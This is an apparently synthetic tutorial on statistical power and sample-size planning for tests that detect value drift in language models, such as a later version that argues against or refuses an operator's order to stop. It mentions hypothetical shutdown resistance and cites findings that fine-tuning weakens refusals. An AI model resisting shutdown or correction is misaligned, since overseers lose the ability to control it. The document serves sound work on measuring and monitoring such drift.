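# Power analysis and sample-size planning for detecting value drift in language models

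## What a value-drift test compares, and what statistical power means

Value drift is a change in the values that a language model expresses or acts on between two versions or two points in time. For example, a model that once accepted an operator's order to shut down may start to argue against it. Researchers test for drift by asking both versions the same questions and comparing the answers. Answers vary even when the model hasn't changed, so a difference between the two sets may be due to drift or chance. Power analysis calculates, before anyone collects data, how large a real change must be for a given test to have a good chance of detecting it.

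### What changes a model after release

Providers sometimes announce when they update the model behind a fixed name. According to Google's developer changelog, the company began routing all requests for gemini-3.7-flash to the newer gemini-3.8-flash on October 8, 2026. Other changes come with no announcement that a tester could easily find. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) compared long conversations with ChatGPT-5 from August and October 2025, all run through one model name that OpenAI can point at new versions. In August the model showed roughly ten times as much harmful behavior, such as feeding a user's delusions, as helpful behavior. In October it showed more helpful than harmful behavior, by a similar margin.

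A dated model name is safer because it is meant to freeze one version, but it doesn't guarantee that the model's behavior stays the same. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) sent byte-identical prompts to gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 in September 2025 and again a year later, asking how much to invest in a start-up whose founder's name and university varied. The overall pattern of bias had changed by more than chance would readily explain. Facchini measured investment bias, not values, and could not tell from the replies whether OpenAI had replaced the model or only changed how it served it. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports a similar change in something closer to values. One component of a model's bias in yes-or-no moral verdicts halved within seven weeks under an unchanged identifier, while a related component stayed the same to three decimal places.

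Customers also change models, mostly by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a narrower set of examples. Fine-tuning can have side effects well beyond the topic of the training. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, describes earlier findings that training on insecure code made a model misbehave on unrelated questions, and that even harmless training data can weaken refusals.

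Accumulated memory is the least studied route to drift. Some chat products carry material from past conversations into new ones, so the model stays fixed but reads more text before each question. Kirgis and colleagues suspected that such memory worsens delusion-feeding behavior, but could not test this. The closest test is one of Kaplan's experiments, which placed 100 past exchanges full of harmful medical advice before each question. The model's answers about its own self-interest stayed within 1 percentage point of its answers after 100 exchanges of correct advice. This is mildly reassuring, though 100 exchanges on a single topic differ greatly from months of use.

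### From an item to a difference

The unit of a drift test is the item, which is one distinct question, dilemma or scenario. A battery is the set of items that measures one value. Some batteries use forced choices, where the model has to pick yes or no, or option A or B. A program can score these without any judgment, so they take little effort to score, but they don't show how close the model came to choosing the other answer.

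On a rating scale, the model instead gives a number, such as its agreement with a statement from 1 to 7, and drift is a change in the average rating. A model may use only a few of the available numbers. When Facchini let models name an investment in euros, one of them gave the same three amounts in 90 to 95% of its answers. The average of such answers changes when the model switches between a few values, so it shouldn't be read as a gradual change of opinion.

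Open answers come closest to ordinary use, but they need a judge, either a person or another model, to read and score each reply, and judges disagree. Kirgis and colleagues had two research assistants and GPT-5 grade the same conversations turn by turn. The research assistants' scores correlated at only 0.41, and each agreed better with GPT-5 than with the other. The main results held whichever grader they used, which matters most for a comparison.

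Suppose the value is acceptance of human oversight. One item might describe an operator ordering the model to stop a long job that is half finished, and ask what the model would do. The tester wraps this item in a template, the instructions and answer format that stay the same for every item, and sends it to the earlier version. The judge then sorts the reply into a category. Kaplan's battery for this value has three categories (accepts, accepts with conditions, refuses). Only plain acceptance counts as aligned and scores 1, while the other two score 0. The tester repeats this for every item in the battery, and the aligned rate is the share of replies that score 1.

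The later version then answers the same items in the same template, and the same judge scores its answers. The measured drift is the later aligned rate minus the earlier one, in percentage points, so a negative number means the later version gave the intended answer less often.

It is better to do this subtraction item by item. With one reply per item from each version, each item's difference is −1, 0 or +1, and the drift is the average of those differences. Statisticians call this a paired comparison. It gives the same estimate as subtracting the two overall averages, but usually with a smaller margin of error, because items that are hard for one version tend to be hard for the other and that shared difficulty cancels out.

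### Why an unchanged model gives different readings

A language model generates its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, then picks one at random according to those probabilities. The temperature setting controls how often it picks less likely tokens. So a model with an 89% chance of giving an aligned reply to an item will give a non-aligned one about one time in nine, even if its values haven't changed.

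Replies to the same prompt often vary even at temperature 0, where the software always picks the most likely token. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this to the way servers process many users' requests together, in batches whose size depends on how busy the server is. Batch size can affect the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and because computers round as they go, a different order can give a different sum. In ordinary computer arithmetic, for example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. The discrepancies inside a model have far smaller effects, but when two tokens are nearly tied, they can change which one is chosen and therefore the rest of the reply. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) also explains that a prompt's reply can change depending on which other prompts share its batch.

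Some items are more exposed than others. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured a negligible effect on tokens whose probability is close to 0 or 1 and a significant effect on those between 0.2 and 0.8. The model's answer to an item will therefore flip more readily when it is nearly evenly split than when it is settled, and this pattern is even stronger for flips caused by ordinary random sampling.

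How much answers vary when a prompt is repeated also depends on the model. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias* found that Claude models gave the same verdict 97.5 to 98.8% of the time when identical prompts were repeated two to four weeks later. A GPT model gave the same verdict only 85.6% of the time when asked again within days, so about one verdict in seven changed without anything that would count as drift.

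Testers often cannot reduce the randomness of a model's responses by lowering its temperature. Google deprecated the temperature setting for its Gemini models in July 2026, and Facchini found that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 does not accept one. Even when the temperature can be lowered, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against doing so just to reduce noise, because it can change the behavior being studied.

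### Standard error, false alarms and misses

Miller starts by treating the items in a battery as a random draw from a much larger pool of items that someone could have written about the same value. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a plain-language companion to Miller's paper, calls this pool the "question universe". The tester wants to know the average drift over the whole pool, and estimates it from one draw of items and one set of replies.

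Imagine running the test again and again with fresh items and fresh replies. The estimates would scatter around the true drift in a roughly bell-shaped curve. The standard error is the standard deviation of that scatter, in other words the typical distance between a reading and the truth. For a paired comparison with independent items it is

SE = s / √n

where s is the standard deviation of the item-by-item differences and n is the number of items. The square root is what makes precision expensive: four times as many items only halve the standard error. About 95% of readings land within 1.96 standard errors of the truth.

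Most testers also need a rule for when to declare drift. Declaring drift when there is none is a false alarm, or Type I error. The significance level is the rate of false alarms the tester will accept, by convention 5%. A two-sided test covers both rises and falls and splits the 5% between them, which puts the thresholds at 1.96 standard errors above and below zero.

A miss, or Type II error, is the opposite failure, in which the drift is real but the reading falls short of the threshold. Power is the probability of avoiding a miss when the true shift has some stated size. The same test can have 19% power against a small shift and 99% against a large one, so a claim of 80% power is incomplete unless it gives the size of the shift. At the usual target of 80%, a test still misses a real shift of the stated size one time in five.

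The minimum detectable effect turns the question around and asks for the smallest true shift that a design detects with the stated power. It follows from two distances:

- The threshold for declaring drift lies 1.96 standard errors from zero.
- If 80% of readings are to clear that threshold, the true shift must lie a further 0.84 standard errors beyond it, because 80% of a bell curve lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its center.

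Adding them gives

minimum detectable effect = (1.96 + 0.84) × SE ≈ 2.8 × SE

Miller derives the same sum for any significance level and any power. For 90% power, 1.28 replaces 0.84 and the factor rises to about 3.24. The extra term is needed because a test has only 50% power to detect a true shift of exactly 1.96 standard errors, since half of all readings would fall below that threshold.

### A running example

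In an invented test, each version gives one reply to each of 100 items. The earlier version's aligned rate is near 89%, and the later version's true rate is 5 points lower. In an average run, about 14 items change from aligned to not aligned and about 9 change the other way. The differences between paired replies have a standard deviation of about 47 points, partly from chance in the replies and partly from real variation between items. Dividing that by the square root of 100 gives a standard error of 4.7 points.

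The threshold for declaring drift is then 1.96 × 4.7, or about 9.2 points. Since the true fall is only 5 points, the tester will detect it only when chance exaggerates it by at least another 4.2 points, which happens in about 19% of runs. In the other 81%, the tester finds no significant change. In about one in seven of all runs, the later version scores as more aligned than the earlier one. Any fall that reaches significance will measure at least 9.2 points, nearly double the true fall.

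Even a measurement that equals the true value doesn't help much. A measured fall of 5 points has a 95% confidence interval from a fall of about 14 points to a rise of about 4, which is compatible with both no drift and a serious problem.

The minimum detectable effect is 2.8 × 4.7, or about 13 points. The later version's aligned rate would have to fall to roughly 76% for this test to detect the drop 80% of the time. An effect of this size is not unusual. One of Miller's worked examples, with 198 questions, noisier scores and one answer per question from each model, gives 13.2 points. The same relation, solved for n, gives the number of items a test needs.

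Asking the same 100 items many more times is easier than writing good new ones, but it helps only up to a point, because items and replies are different kinds of sample. More replies to an item give a better estimate of how the model behaves on that item. They carry no information about items that weren't asked, and the claim is about the value in general. If the drift lies mostly in situations that the items leave out, no number of replies will reveal it. Facchini's audit shows how much the distinction can matter. Each run had 5,400 replies but only 36 founder names, which serve as the items. In the first year's data the model favored founders with French names, and a year later that premium had vanished. If every reply counts as independent, a change that large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times, even after correction for testing nine effects. With the 36 names as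 the unit, the corrected figure is 13%, and none of the nine changes is statistically significant on its own.

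## Deciding which shift the test must detect

A tester can use the standard error and the factor of 2.8 to calculate how many items are needed to detect a given shift. The tester first has to decide what the result will apply to, which version to compare against, how large a shift matters, how often the test may be wrong and which settings to run the model with. It helps to write these decisions down before collecting data, because some of them can change whether the same replies count as significant.

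### These items, or the value behind them

Suppose a model always gives the same answer to the same question. After an update, 5 of the 100 items in a battery change from aligned to not aligned, and 1 changes the other way. The aligned rate has fallen by 4 points, and asking the same questions again would give the same figure. But a tester who had written 100 different items about the same value would probably have measured a different change. The standard error across items, s / √n, is 2.4 points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 8.7 points to a rise of 0.7. The test therefore hasn't established that the model's value has changed, even though its answers to these items certainly have.

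The items are fixed if the claim is about these items alone. A repeat of the test would use the same ones, so only the replies would vary by chance. If the claim is about the value, the items are a sample from a wider pool, as Miller treats them, and the choice of items also adds random variation.

In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) formally defined this distinction in AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026). Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed questions in a benchmark, and generalized accuracy is performance on all potential questions similar to those. Both terms concern correct answers, but the distinction also applies to aligned rates. NIST's summary of the work, *New Report*, notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized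 accuracy. The usual formula gives a valid interval for generalized accuracy, but the interval is too wide for benchmark accuracy because the formula counts differences between questions as noise. To get the narrower interval, a tester needs several replies per question to measure the noise in the replies separately.

There is a good case for fixed items in some tests. Ye (2026), in *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation*, argues that the items themselves are the right target when someone compares two models on the same problems or audits a fixed item bank. Fixed items also suit a customer who only wants to know whether a provider has altered the model behind a fixed name, since a real change on any set of items shows that it has.

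Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, is stricter and accepts treating questions as fixed only when those particular questions are the goal, as in a driving theory test with a published question list. This is rarely true of a value battery. A set of 100 invented dilemmas about shutdown, for example, matters because it represents situations that nobody has written down, so a claim of value drift should normally treat its items as sampled.

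Error bars include the variation in drift from item to item only when the items are treated as sampled rather than fixed, and this works only if the items resemble a random draw from the pool. Real batteries usually come from a few authors with particular habits, and *Bounded Difference Concentration for Infinitely Exchangeable Sequences* (2026) explains that one benchmark is not enough to prove that its items represent a wider population. If every item is about stopping a job and none is about changing the model's goals, the interval won't widen to account for the missing topic.

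Neither error bar includes error from the choice of judge. According to *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), disagreement between judges adds an error that adding more items cannot remove.

### Which version to compare against

A comparison with the previous version isolates the latest update, but a series of small changes can pass one at a time. Medical researchers call this biocreep. In *Is there a danger of “biocreep” with non-inferiority trials?*, Beryl and Vach (2011) describe how a slightly inferior treatment becomes the comparator for the next generation of trials, so that treatments get worse over time. In *A victim of its own progress*, Lev, Borovoi and colleagues (2026) recommend preventing this by tying the permitted loss at least partly to the original trials against placebo.

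Small shifts can add up over several model updates without being detected if each update is compared only with the one before it. Suppose a test has 80% power to detect a 5-point shift, and ten updates each lower the aligned rate by 1 point. Each update has about a 9% chance of raising an alarm, barely above the 5% chance when nothing has changed. If the tester compares the tenth update with the original release instead, the fall is 10 points, and the same test would almost always detect it.

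The original release therefore makes a good second reference, although a comparison with it cannot show which update caused the change. Once the provider retires it, testers can still rescore its stored replies with the current judge, but they cannot rerun it on today's servers. This matters because Kaplan found that readings of one unmodified model differed by up to about 3 points between server instances. A tester should save the original's replies and also run it beside each new version for as long as possible.

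Someone who fine-tunes a model can also train a second copy on harmless data and use it as the reference. Kaplan trained one copy on harmful medical advice and another on correct answers to the same questions, with the same amount of training, so that a difference between them reflects the harmful content and not fine-tuning in general. One model refused 87.1% of harmful requests before any fine-tuning, 78.6% after training on correct advice and 62.3% after training on harmful advice. The harmful content accounted for 16.3 points of the 24.8-point fall and fine-tuning in general for the other 8.5, although the 8.5 was within the noise.

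Someone choosing between training sets needs the 16.3 figure, while someone deciding whether to release the fine-tuned model needs the 24.8, because users will experience the whole change, whatever its cause. Running the unmodified model as well as the matched copy, as Kaplan did, is worthwhile because it gives both figures. Customers who only receive a provider's updates can't make a matched copy, so they have to choose an earlier version to compare against.

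### How large a shift matters

The target is the smallest shift that the test should reliably detect. With one reply per item and 80% power, the number of items is

n = (2.8 × s / target)²

so halving the target quadruples the number of items. This makes it tempting to choose whatever target the budget allows. Cook, Julious and colleagues (2018), in *DELTA2 guidance on choosing the target difference*, a guide for clinical trials, note that many trials appear to do just that. They ask instead for a difference that at least one affected group, such as patients or health professionals, considers important. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) has similar advice for software teams, which is to aim for the smallest change that would lead to a different decision.

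It can be hard to justify a particular figure for the shift a test must detect. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) reports a study planned around a 25% reduction in a chatbot's persuasiveness. Its authors write, "We have no scientific justification for this number."

One way to choose a target is to work back from what would happen in use. Suppose the staff of the company in the running example give the model 1,000 stop orders a month. At an aligned rate of 89%, it argues or sets conditions about 110 times, and an engineer has to step in each time. The engineers can handle at most 160 such cases a month, and beyond that the company would go back to the earlier version. That leaves room for 50 more cases per 1,000 orders, so the target is a drop of 5 percentage points. This assumes that the aligned rate falls as much in daily use as on the battery, which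 the tester should check against real logs if there are any. If even one extra refusal in 10,000 orders would be unacceptable, the target is 0.01 points, which is far too small for any practical battery to detect, and the company needs a safeguard that doesn't depend on the model's answers.

When the consequences of drift are hard to count, a tester can choose a target shift by inducing drift deliberately. Kaplan fine-tuned models on data in which a known share of the answers was harmful, and measured how far each share moved the aligned rate. A company could do the same, decide what share it would never knowingly accept in its own training data, and design its test to detect the shift which that share produces. Cook and colleagues describe a related approach in medicine, the anchor method, which links an unfamiliar scale to an outcome whose importance people already agree on. Inducing drift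 requires a model that the tester can fine-tune, and the resulting target may not carry over to another model or training topic.

The shift observed in a pilot study is a poor target because it comes from a small sample, often overstates the true shift, and doesn't show how much drift would matter. A tester who tries several values and follows up the one that moved most is partly selecting for chance variation. In Kaplan's preliminary run, self-interest fell by about 18 points, which was one reason for studying it further. It fell by 12 points when tested with new questions. Albers and Lakens (2018), in *When power analyses based on pilot data are biased*, call the general problem follow-up bias.

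In the running example, a fall measured in a 100-item pilot is significant only if it is at least 9.2 points. A tester who then plans for a 9.2-point fall will use about 205 items and have 33% power to detect the true fall of 5 points, instead of the planned 80%. *Replication concerns in sports and exercise science* gives a more extreme case, where an inflated estimate from an earlier study leaves the next study with 19% power. A pilot is still useful for estimating s, the standard deviation of the differences.

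Standardized effect sizes are no better as targets. Cohen's d divides the shift by the standard deviation, and by convention 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. *A tutorial for calculating field-specific effect size distributions* gives the example of a researcher who expects a medium effect and so plans a one-sided paired test with only 27 observations. In the running example, s is 47 points, so a medium shift would be a 23.5-point fall in the aligned rate, from 89% to about 65%. The 5-point fall that overwhelms the engineers has a d of 0.11, which is below the threshold for a small effect.

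The label also depends on the design of the test. If the tester averages several replies per item and s drops to 30 points, the same 5-point fall has a d of 0.17, even though the model behaves the same way under both designs. Percentage points are easier to connect to consequences, and Cook and colleagues call setting a target by standardized effect size alone a last resort.

A test with 80% power to detect a 5-point shift will give a significant result whenever the measured shift exceeds 3.5 points. A shift too small to matter can therefore produce a significant result, so the tester should look at the whole confidence interval before acting on the result.

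### How often the test may be wrong

Clinical trials typically aim for 80% or 90% power, and some researchers advise 95%. The table shows what each level requires in the running example, with a two-sided 5% significance level, one reply per item and s = 47 points.

| Power | Real shifts of the target size missed | Factor | Items needed for a 5-point shift | Shift detectable with 100 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
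| 80% | 1 in 5 | 2.80 | about 690 | 13.2 points |
| 90% | 1 in 10 | 3.24 | about 930 | 15.2 points |
| 95% | 1 in 20 | 3.60 | about 1,150 | 16.9 points |

Compared with 80% power, 90% power takes about a third more items and 95% takes about two thirds more. Kaplan suggests higher power for monitoring in which a missed drift is considered the worse error. It often is, because a false alarm may require only a second run with fresh items, while a missed drift continues to affect users until something else reveals it.

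How often drift occurs matters too. Suppose 10 updates in 100 contain a 5-point drift and the other 90 contain none. At 80% power, the tester misses 2 drifts and raises 4 or 5 false alarms. At 90% power, the tester misses only 1, so the extra 240 items prevent one miss per hundred updates. If only 1 update in 100 drifts, about six alarms in seven are false at 80% power, and staff may stop taking them seriously. The planning form *sample size justification* includes the option of balancing the two error rates by how serious each error is when someone must decide with limited data. For a drift test, this could mean accepting a 10% false alarm rate, which reduces the items needed from 690 to about 550.

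A one-sided test at the 5% level also needs about 550 items. It puts the whole 5% on one side, usually on a fall in the aligned rate, and so lowers the threshold from 1.96 to 1.645 standard errors. In exchange, it can never declare a rise, however large. A rise can be bad in itself, for example if a model that accepts more orders to stop also accepts them from people with no authority to give them. It can also be a sign of damage elsewhere. When Kaplan fine-tuned a model on correct advice and ran it with reasoning off, its aligned rate on self-interest rose by 5 points while it refused 31 points fewer harmful requests. A one-sided test for falls in self-interest would have ignored the rise. (The rise was no longer significant once Kaplan set aside replies that took no position.)

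A one-sided test for a drop makes sense only if no rise, however large, would lead to action. The tester also has to choose the direction before seeing the data, because choosing it afterwards raises the false alarm rate from 5% to 10%.

### The settings are part of what the test measures

A drift test compares models under particular settings, and its result may not hold under others. Kaplan treats the temperature and the reasoning setting as part of what is being tested, and found that the same fine-tuned model could look unchanged with reasoning on but show a large drift with reasoning off.

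Temperature affects where the noise comes from as well as how the model behaves. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, Wang found that total noise was similar at temperatures 0.8 and 0.2, but most of it came from variation among replies to the same question at 0.8 and from the choice of questions at 0.2. Extra replies per question would therefore help much less at 0.2, and a pilot at one temperature is a poor guide to a test at another.

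The system prompt, the text an operator places before the conversation, can change which answer is aligned. Some of Kaplan's questions depend on who has authority over the model, which the system prompt can establish. Without the system prompt, refusing an order to stop might be right.

It makes sense to test under the settings that users get. If they get more than one, such as reasoning on and off, each needs its own test with enough items. If the new version doesn't support a setting that the old one used, the comparison measures the combined effect of changing the model and its settings, and the tester should describe the result that way.

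### A specification for the running example

Cook and colleagues ask trial planners to state the outcome, the significance level and power, the target with the expected rate in the comparison group, and the reason for the target. With the other decisions added, the specification might be:

- The test asks whether the model's acceptance of human oversight has changed across situations like those in the battery, so the items count as a sample.
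- The tester compares the new version with the one now in use, running both in the same week with the same template and judge. A second comparison uses the original release.
- The outcome is the average item-by-item difference in aligned rate. The current version's expected rate is 89%.
- The target is a shift of 5 points, because a fall of that size would raise the number of interventions from 110 to 160 per 1,000 stop orders, the most the engineers can handle.
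- The test is two-sided at the 5% level, with 80% power for a 5-point shift. The same design has 90% power for a shift of 5.8 points.
- Both versions run with the system prompt, temperature and reasoning setting that the company uses in production.
- With one reply per item and an assumed standard deviation of 47 points, the test needs about 690 items. The existing battery has 100.

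## Where the noise comes from

The 47-point standard deviation in the running example combines random variation in the model's replies with differences in drift between items. Whether more replies or more items would reduce the noise more depends on how much each source contributes. The 47 points don't include the variation that templates and judges add.

### One version

Suppose one version answers one item once. Let x be the item's own aligned rate, meaning the share of aligned replies the version would give if someone asked that item endlessly. The score y is 1 or 0, so chance makes it differ from x. Let μ be the average of x over the whole pool of possible items. Then

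y − μ = (x − μ) + (y − x)

Here x − μ is how far the item differs from a typical item, and y − x is how far the reply differs from what is typical for that item. To get the variance, square both sides and average over items and replies. Squaring also produces a cross term, 2(x − μ)(y − x). On any given item the chance part averages zero, so the cross term does too, which leaves

Var(y) = Var(x) + σ²

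Var(x) is the variance in aligned rates between items. The sampling variance, σ², is the variance among replies to the same item, averaged over items. This equation is the law of total variance, which Miller applies to language model tests.

When scores are 0 or 1, an item with aligned rate x has a sampling variance of x(1 − x). That is 0.25 at a rate of 50%, 0.098 at 89% and 0.01 at 99%. The total, Var(y), is μ(1 − μ), so it depends only on the average rate. At 89% it is 0.098 however alike or unlike the items are, but the split can vary a lot:

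- If all 100 items have a rate of 89%, the whole 0.098 is sampling variance.
- If 80 items have a rate of 99% and 20 have a rate of 49%, the average is still 89%, but only 0.058 is sampling variance. The other 0.040 is variance between items.

### The difference between two versions

In a paired comparison, suppose the later version's aligned rate on an item equals the earlier one's plus a shift d. Then

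measured difference = d + (chance in the later reply) − (chance in the earlier reply)

The item's original aligned rate has dropped out, which is why shared difficulty cancels. Squaring and averaging as before gives

s² = ω² + σ_A² + σ_B²

where ω², the between-item variance of the drift, is the variance of d across items, and σ_A² and σ_B² are the sampling variances of the earlier and later versions. The two chance parts add up because each version's reply comes from its own random draw.

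Pairing helps most when items differ a lot in difficulty. For an unchanged model on the battery with 80 easy items and 20 hard ones, ω² is zero, and the variance of a difference is 2 × 0.058, or 0.116, when both runs use the same items. If each run used a separate draw of items, the variance would be 2 × 0.098, or 0.196. With 100 items, pairing cuts the standard error from 4.4 points to 3.4. If every item had a rate of 89%, pairing would not reduce the standard error, because the items would not differ in difficulty.

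Pairing can't remove uneven drift. In the running example, every item starts at 89%, then a tenth of the items fall by 50 points and the rest stay put. The mean fall is 5 points, and

ω² = 0.1 × 0.50² − 0.05² = 0.0225

The sampling variance is 0.098 for the earlier version and 0.112 for the later one, whose replies to the affected items are less predictable. Using 0.10 for both gives an s² of 0.2225 and an s of 47 points. Random variation in the replies accounts for 90% of s².

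Averaging K replies per item from each version divides the sampling variances by K but leaves ω² alone:

SE² = (ω² + σ_A²/K + σ_B²/K) / n

With 100 items, the standard error is 4.7 points with one reply per item and 2.1 points with ten. Even unlimited replies would leave it at 1.5 points, because the items are chosen at random. A fresh set of 100 would contain about 10 affected items, but 7 or 13 would not be unusual, and the true fall over those items would then be 3.5 or 6.5 points.

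A change that affects only a narrow kind of situation is harder to measure than an even change of the same average size. If every item fell by exactly 5 points, ω² would be zero, and 100 items with enough replies would be sufficient to measure the drift almost perfectly. If instead about one item in 18 fell from 89% to zero and the others did not change, the average fall would be the same, but ω² would be 0.042, nearly twice the figure in the running example.

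Lowering the temperature doesn't solve the problem of sampling noise, because it can turn sampling variance into variance between items. Miller gives the example of a true-or-false test where the model's rates of correct answers on different items are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. At temperature 0, each rate rounds to 0 or 100%, and the variance between items triples, from 1/12 to 1/4. This can also exaggerate drift. An item whose rate of aligned answers falls from 51% to 49% would go from always aligned to never aligned at temperature 0.

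### How large each part is in practice

The best evidence on how the two parts compare comes from Wang, who calls them prediction noise (chance in the answers) and data noise (the choice of questions). Wang compared every model with every other on the same questions, which gave more than 100,000 pairs across many tests. Wang kept only pairs with fairly close scores, because the result isn't in doubt when one model is far ahead.

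At temperatures between 0.7 and 1, randomness in the answers usually added more noise to a paired difference than the choice of questions did. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, Wang had about 1,000 answers per question from each model. The standard error from the choice of questions was typically less than half the standard error from randomness in the answers, so its variance was less than a quarter as large.

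The gap was wider for closely related models. Wang compared two training runs that began from the same checkpoint, or saved copy of a model, on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks. The standard error from the choice of tasks was about a sixth of the standard error from chance. With one answer per task, the difference between the runs was 1.7 standard errors, which was not significant. Averaging over five successive checkpoints raised it to 3.5. This comparison is the most like a drift test because both models were trained from the same one.

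Pairing and averaging reduce different parts of the noise, so using both reduces it much more than using either alone. Wang illustrates this with HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, and models that solve about half of them. With one answer per problem and no pairing, the difference between two models' scores must reach 11 percentage points to be significant. Pairing or averaging alone lowers this threshold to 8 points, and using both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

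Wang also found that the total noise is predictable. With one answer per question from each model, the variance of a paired difference is close to p(1 − p), where p is a model's accuracy. It would be 2p(1 − p) if all questions were equally hard. The lower variance fits Wang's data, in which better models get many questions nearly always right or nearly always wrong, so chance affects their scores less.

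If value batteries followed the same rule, a model with an aligned rate of 89% would have a variance of 0.098 instead of the running example's 0.2225. The standard deviation would be 31 points, and a test for a 5-point shift would need about 310 items instead of 690. The running example is pessimistic because it gives every item the same starting rate.

The lower figure may not apply to tests of values, however. All of Wang's data come from tests with correct answers, and Wang leaves open whether the findings hold for other kinds. Models trained on similar data tend to find the same mathematics problems hard, but a dilemma about shutdown that is hard for one version might not be hard for another. Even on tests with correct answers, Wang reports that the noise is close to the higher figure when models do little better than guess on multiple-choice questions. The same may be true of forced-choice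 value questions when a model has no settled view on the dilemma.

The study of yes-or-no moral verdicts gives a rough estimate of σ² for questions closer to values. Two replies to an item with aligned rate x disagree with probability 2x(1 − x), so the sampling variance σ² is half the average rate of disagreement. Claude models rarely changed a verdict when asked again, which implies a σ² of about 0.01, while a GPT model changed about one verdict in seven, which implies about 0.07.

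With a model as consistent as those Claude models, drift may appear as complete reversals on a few items. If one item in 20 went from always aligned to never aligned, the average fall would again be 5 points, but ω² would be 0.0475 and the two sampling variances would total 0.02. Differences between items would then account for 70% of the variance, compared with 10% in the running example. So Wang's finding that chance usually accounts for most of the variance may not hold for a very consistent model.

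### Adding templates and judges

So far the test has used only one template and one judge. Generalizability theory, a branch of educational measurement, treats both choices as further sources of variation. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, explains that a score is dependable only to the extent that it would stay similar with other items, judges and occasions the tester could equally well have used.

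Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, applies the theory to AI tests with a mixed model. This is a statistical model that combines fixed effects, such as the temperature the tester chose, with random effects, such as items and prompt wordings that stand for a larger pool. Adapted to a drift test, it could read

score = version average + item + template + judge
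+ item × template + item × judge + template × judge
+ version × item + version × template + version × judge
+ remainder

A term with a × is an interaction, an effect that appears only in a particular combination. For example, item × judge covers a judge who is unusually strict about one dilemma but not the others. If both versions get the same items, templates and judges, subtracting one version's scores from the other's removes every term that doesn't involve the version.

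| Source of variation | Example in a test about shutdown | Effect on the measured drift |
|---|---|---|
| Item | Both versions resist more when stopping would endanger a patient | Cancels |
| Template | One answer format makes both versions sound more compliant | Cancels |
| Judge | One judge counts conditional acceptance as aligned | Cancels |
| Version × item | The later version resists only orders to abandon half-finished work | Remains; shrinks with more items |
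| Version × template | The later version resists only when the template asks for reasons | Remains; shrinks with more templates |
| Version × judge | The later version's new phrasing sounds like refusal to one judge but not to another | Remains; shrinks with more judges |
| Chance in the replies | The same version accepts an order once and refuses it the next time | Remains; shrinks with more items or more replies |

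With n items, T templates, J judges and K replies per item from each version, the variance of the measured drift is approximately

ω²/n + ω_T²/T + ω_J²/J + (σ_A² + σ_B²)/(nK)

where ω_T² is the variance of the drift from one template to another, and ω_J² is the same for judges. The full formula has smaller terms for combinations such as version × item × judge, which shrinks with n × J.

Averaging shrinks each term according to the number of independent draws of that source in the test. The template term doesn't include n, because a thousand items in one template all share that template's peculiarities. Extra judges don't reduce the random variation in the tested model's replies, because they all score the same replies.

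Which terms count as error depends on the claim. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026), a tutorial on using language models as raters, distinguishes relative from absolute error. Relative error affects comparisons, while absolute error also includes anything that moves all scores up or down together. A uniformly strict judge is therefore a problem for a company that requires an aligned rate of at least 85%, but much less of one for a company that only wants to know whether the rate has changed, provided it keeps the same judge.

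Kishore's worked example shows that a judge's consistency with itself can overstate the reliability of its ratings. In the simulated data, three language models rated 120 written requests by learners of English, using four wordings of the instructions. When one model rated the same texts repeatedly with the same wording, the reliability was 0.93 out of 1. Counting the choice of model and wording as sources of error lowered the reliability of a single rating to 0.74. Averaging five repeated ratings raised it only to 0.78, while averaging four ratings from two models and two wordings raised it to 0.88. Because the data are simulated, these figures illustrate the method but don't measure how much real judges disagree.

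A tester can also treat the judge as fixed, which removes the version × judge term from the error. In Kishore's example, treating the three models as the only ones of interest raised reliability from 0.93 to 0.98 for the average of all three models and four wordings. The gain comes entirely from narrowing the claim. In a drift test, the result would describe only how the replies changed as scored by that judge.

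### What Messing found

One of Messing's demonstrations uses AILuminate, a safety benchmark covering 12 hazard categories. Three language models judged 141 items, each a test prompt and a model's reply, using five wordings of the instructions, three temperatures and eight repetitions. Differences in the judges' overall strictness made up 43.8% of the variance of the average safety score, and disagreements over particular items (item × judge) made up another 16.7%. In this demonstration and a similar one on political ideology, standard errors that ignored choices such as the judge and the wording were 53 to 70% smaller than the corrected ones.

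Messing also projected how design changes would affect the variance of the average score if these judges were the only ones of interest. Doubling the number of items would cut the variance by 38.7%, and adding five repeated ratings would cut it by less than 0.1%. Using one judge instead of three would roughly double it.

The share of variance from the item × judge interaction more than doubled when three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) replaced the original judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5). This suggests that the disagreement wasn't due to weak or mismatched judges.

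The sources of noise are different for MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, because it has an answer key and needs no judge. In Messing's analysis of 200 of its questions, differences between questions on the same subject accounted for 43% of the variance in single scores, and questions that were unusually hard for one model accounted for another 21%. Chance in the answers contributed 20%, and rewording the prompt contributed less than 1%. Using these estimates to reallocate the same number of model calls roughly halved the error measured against the answer key.

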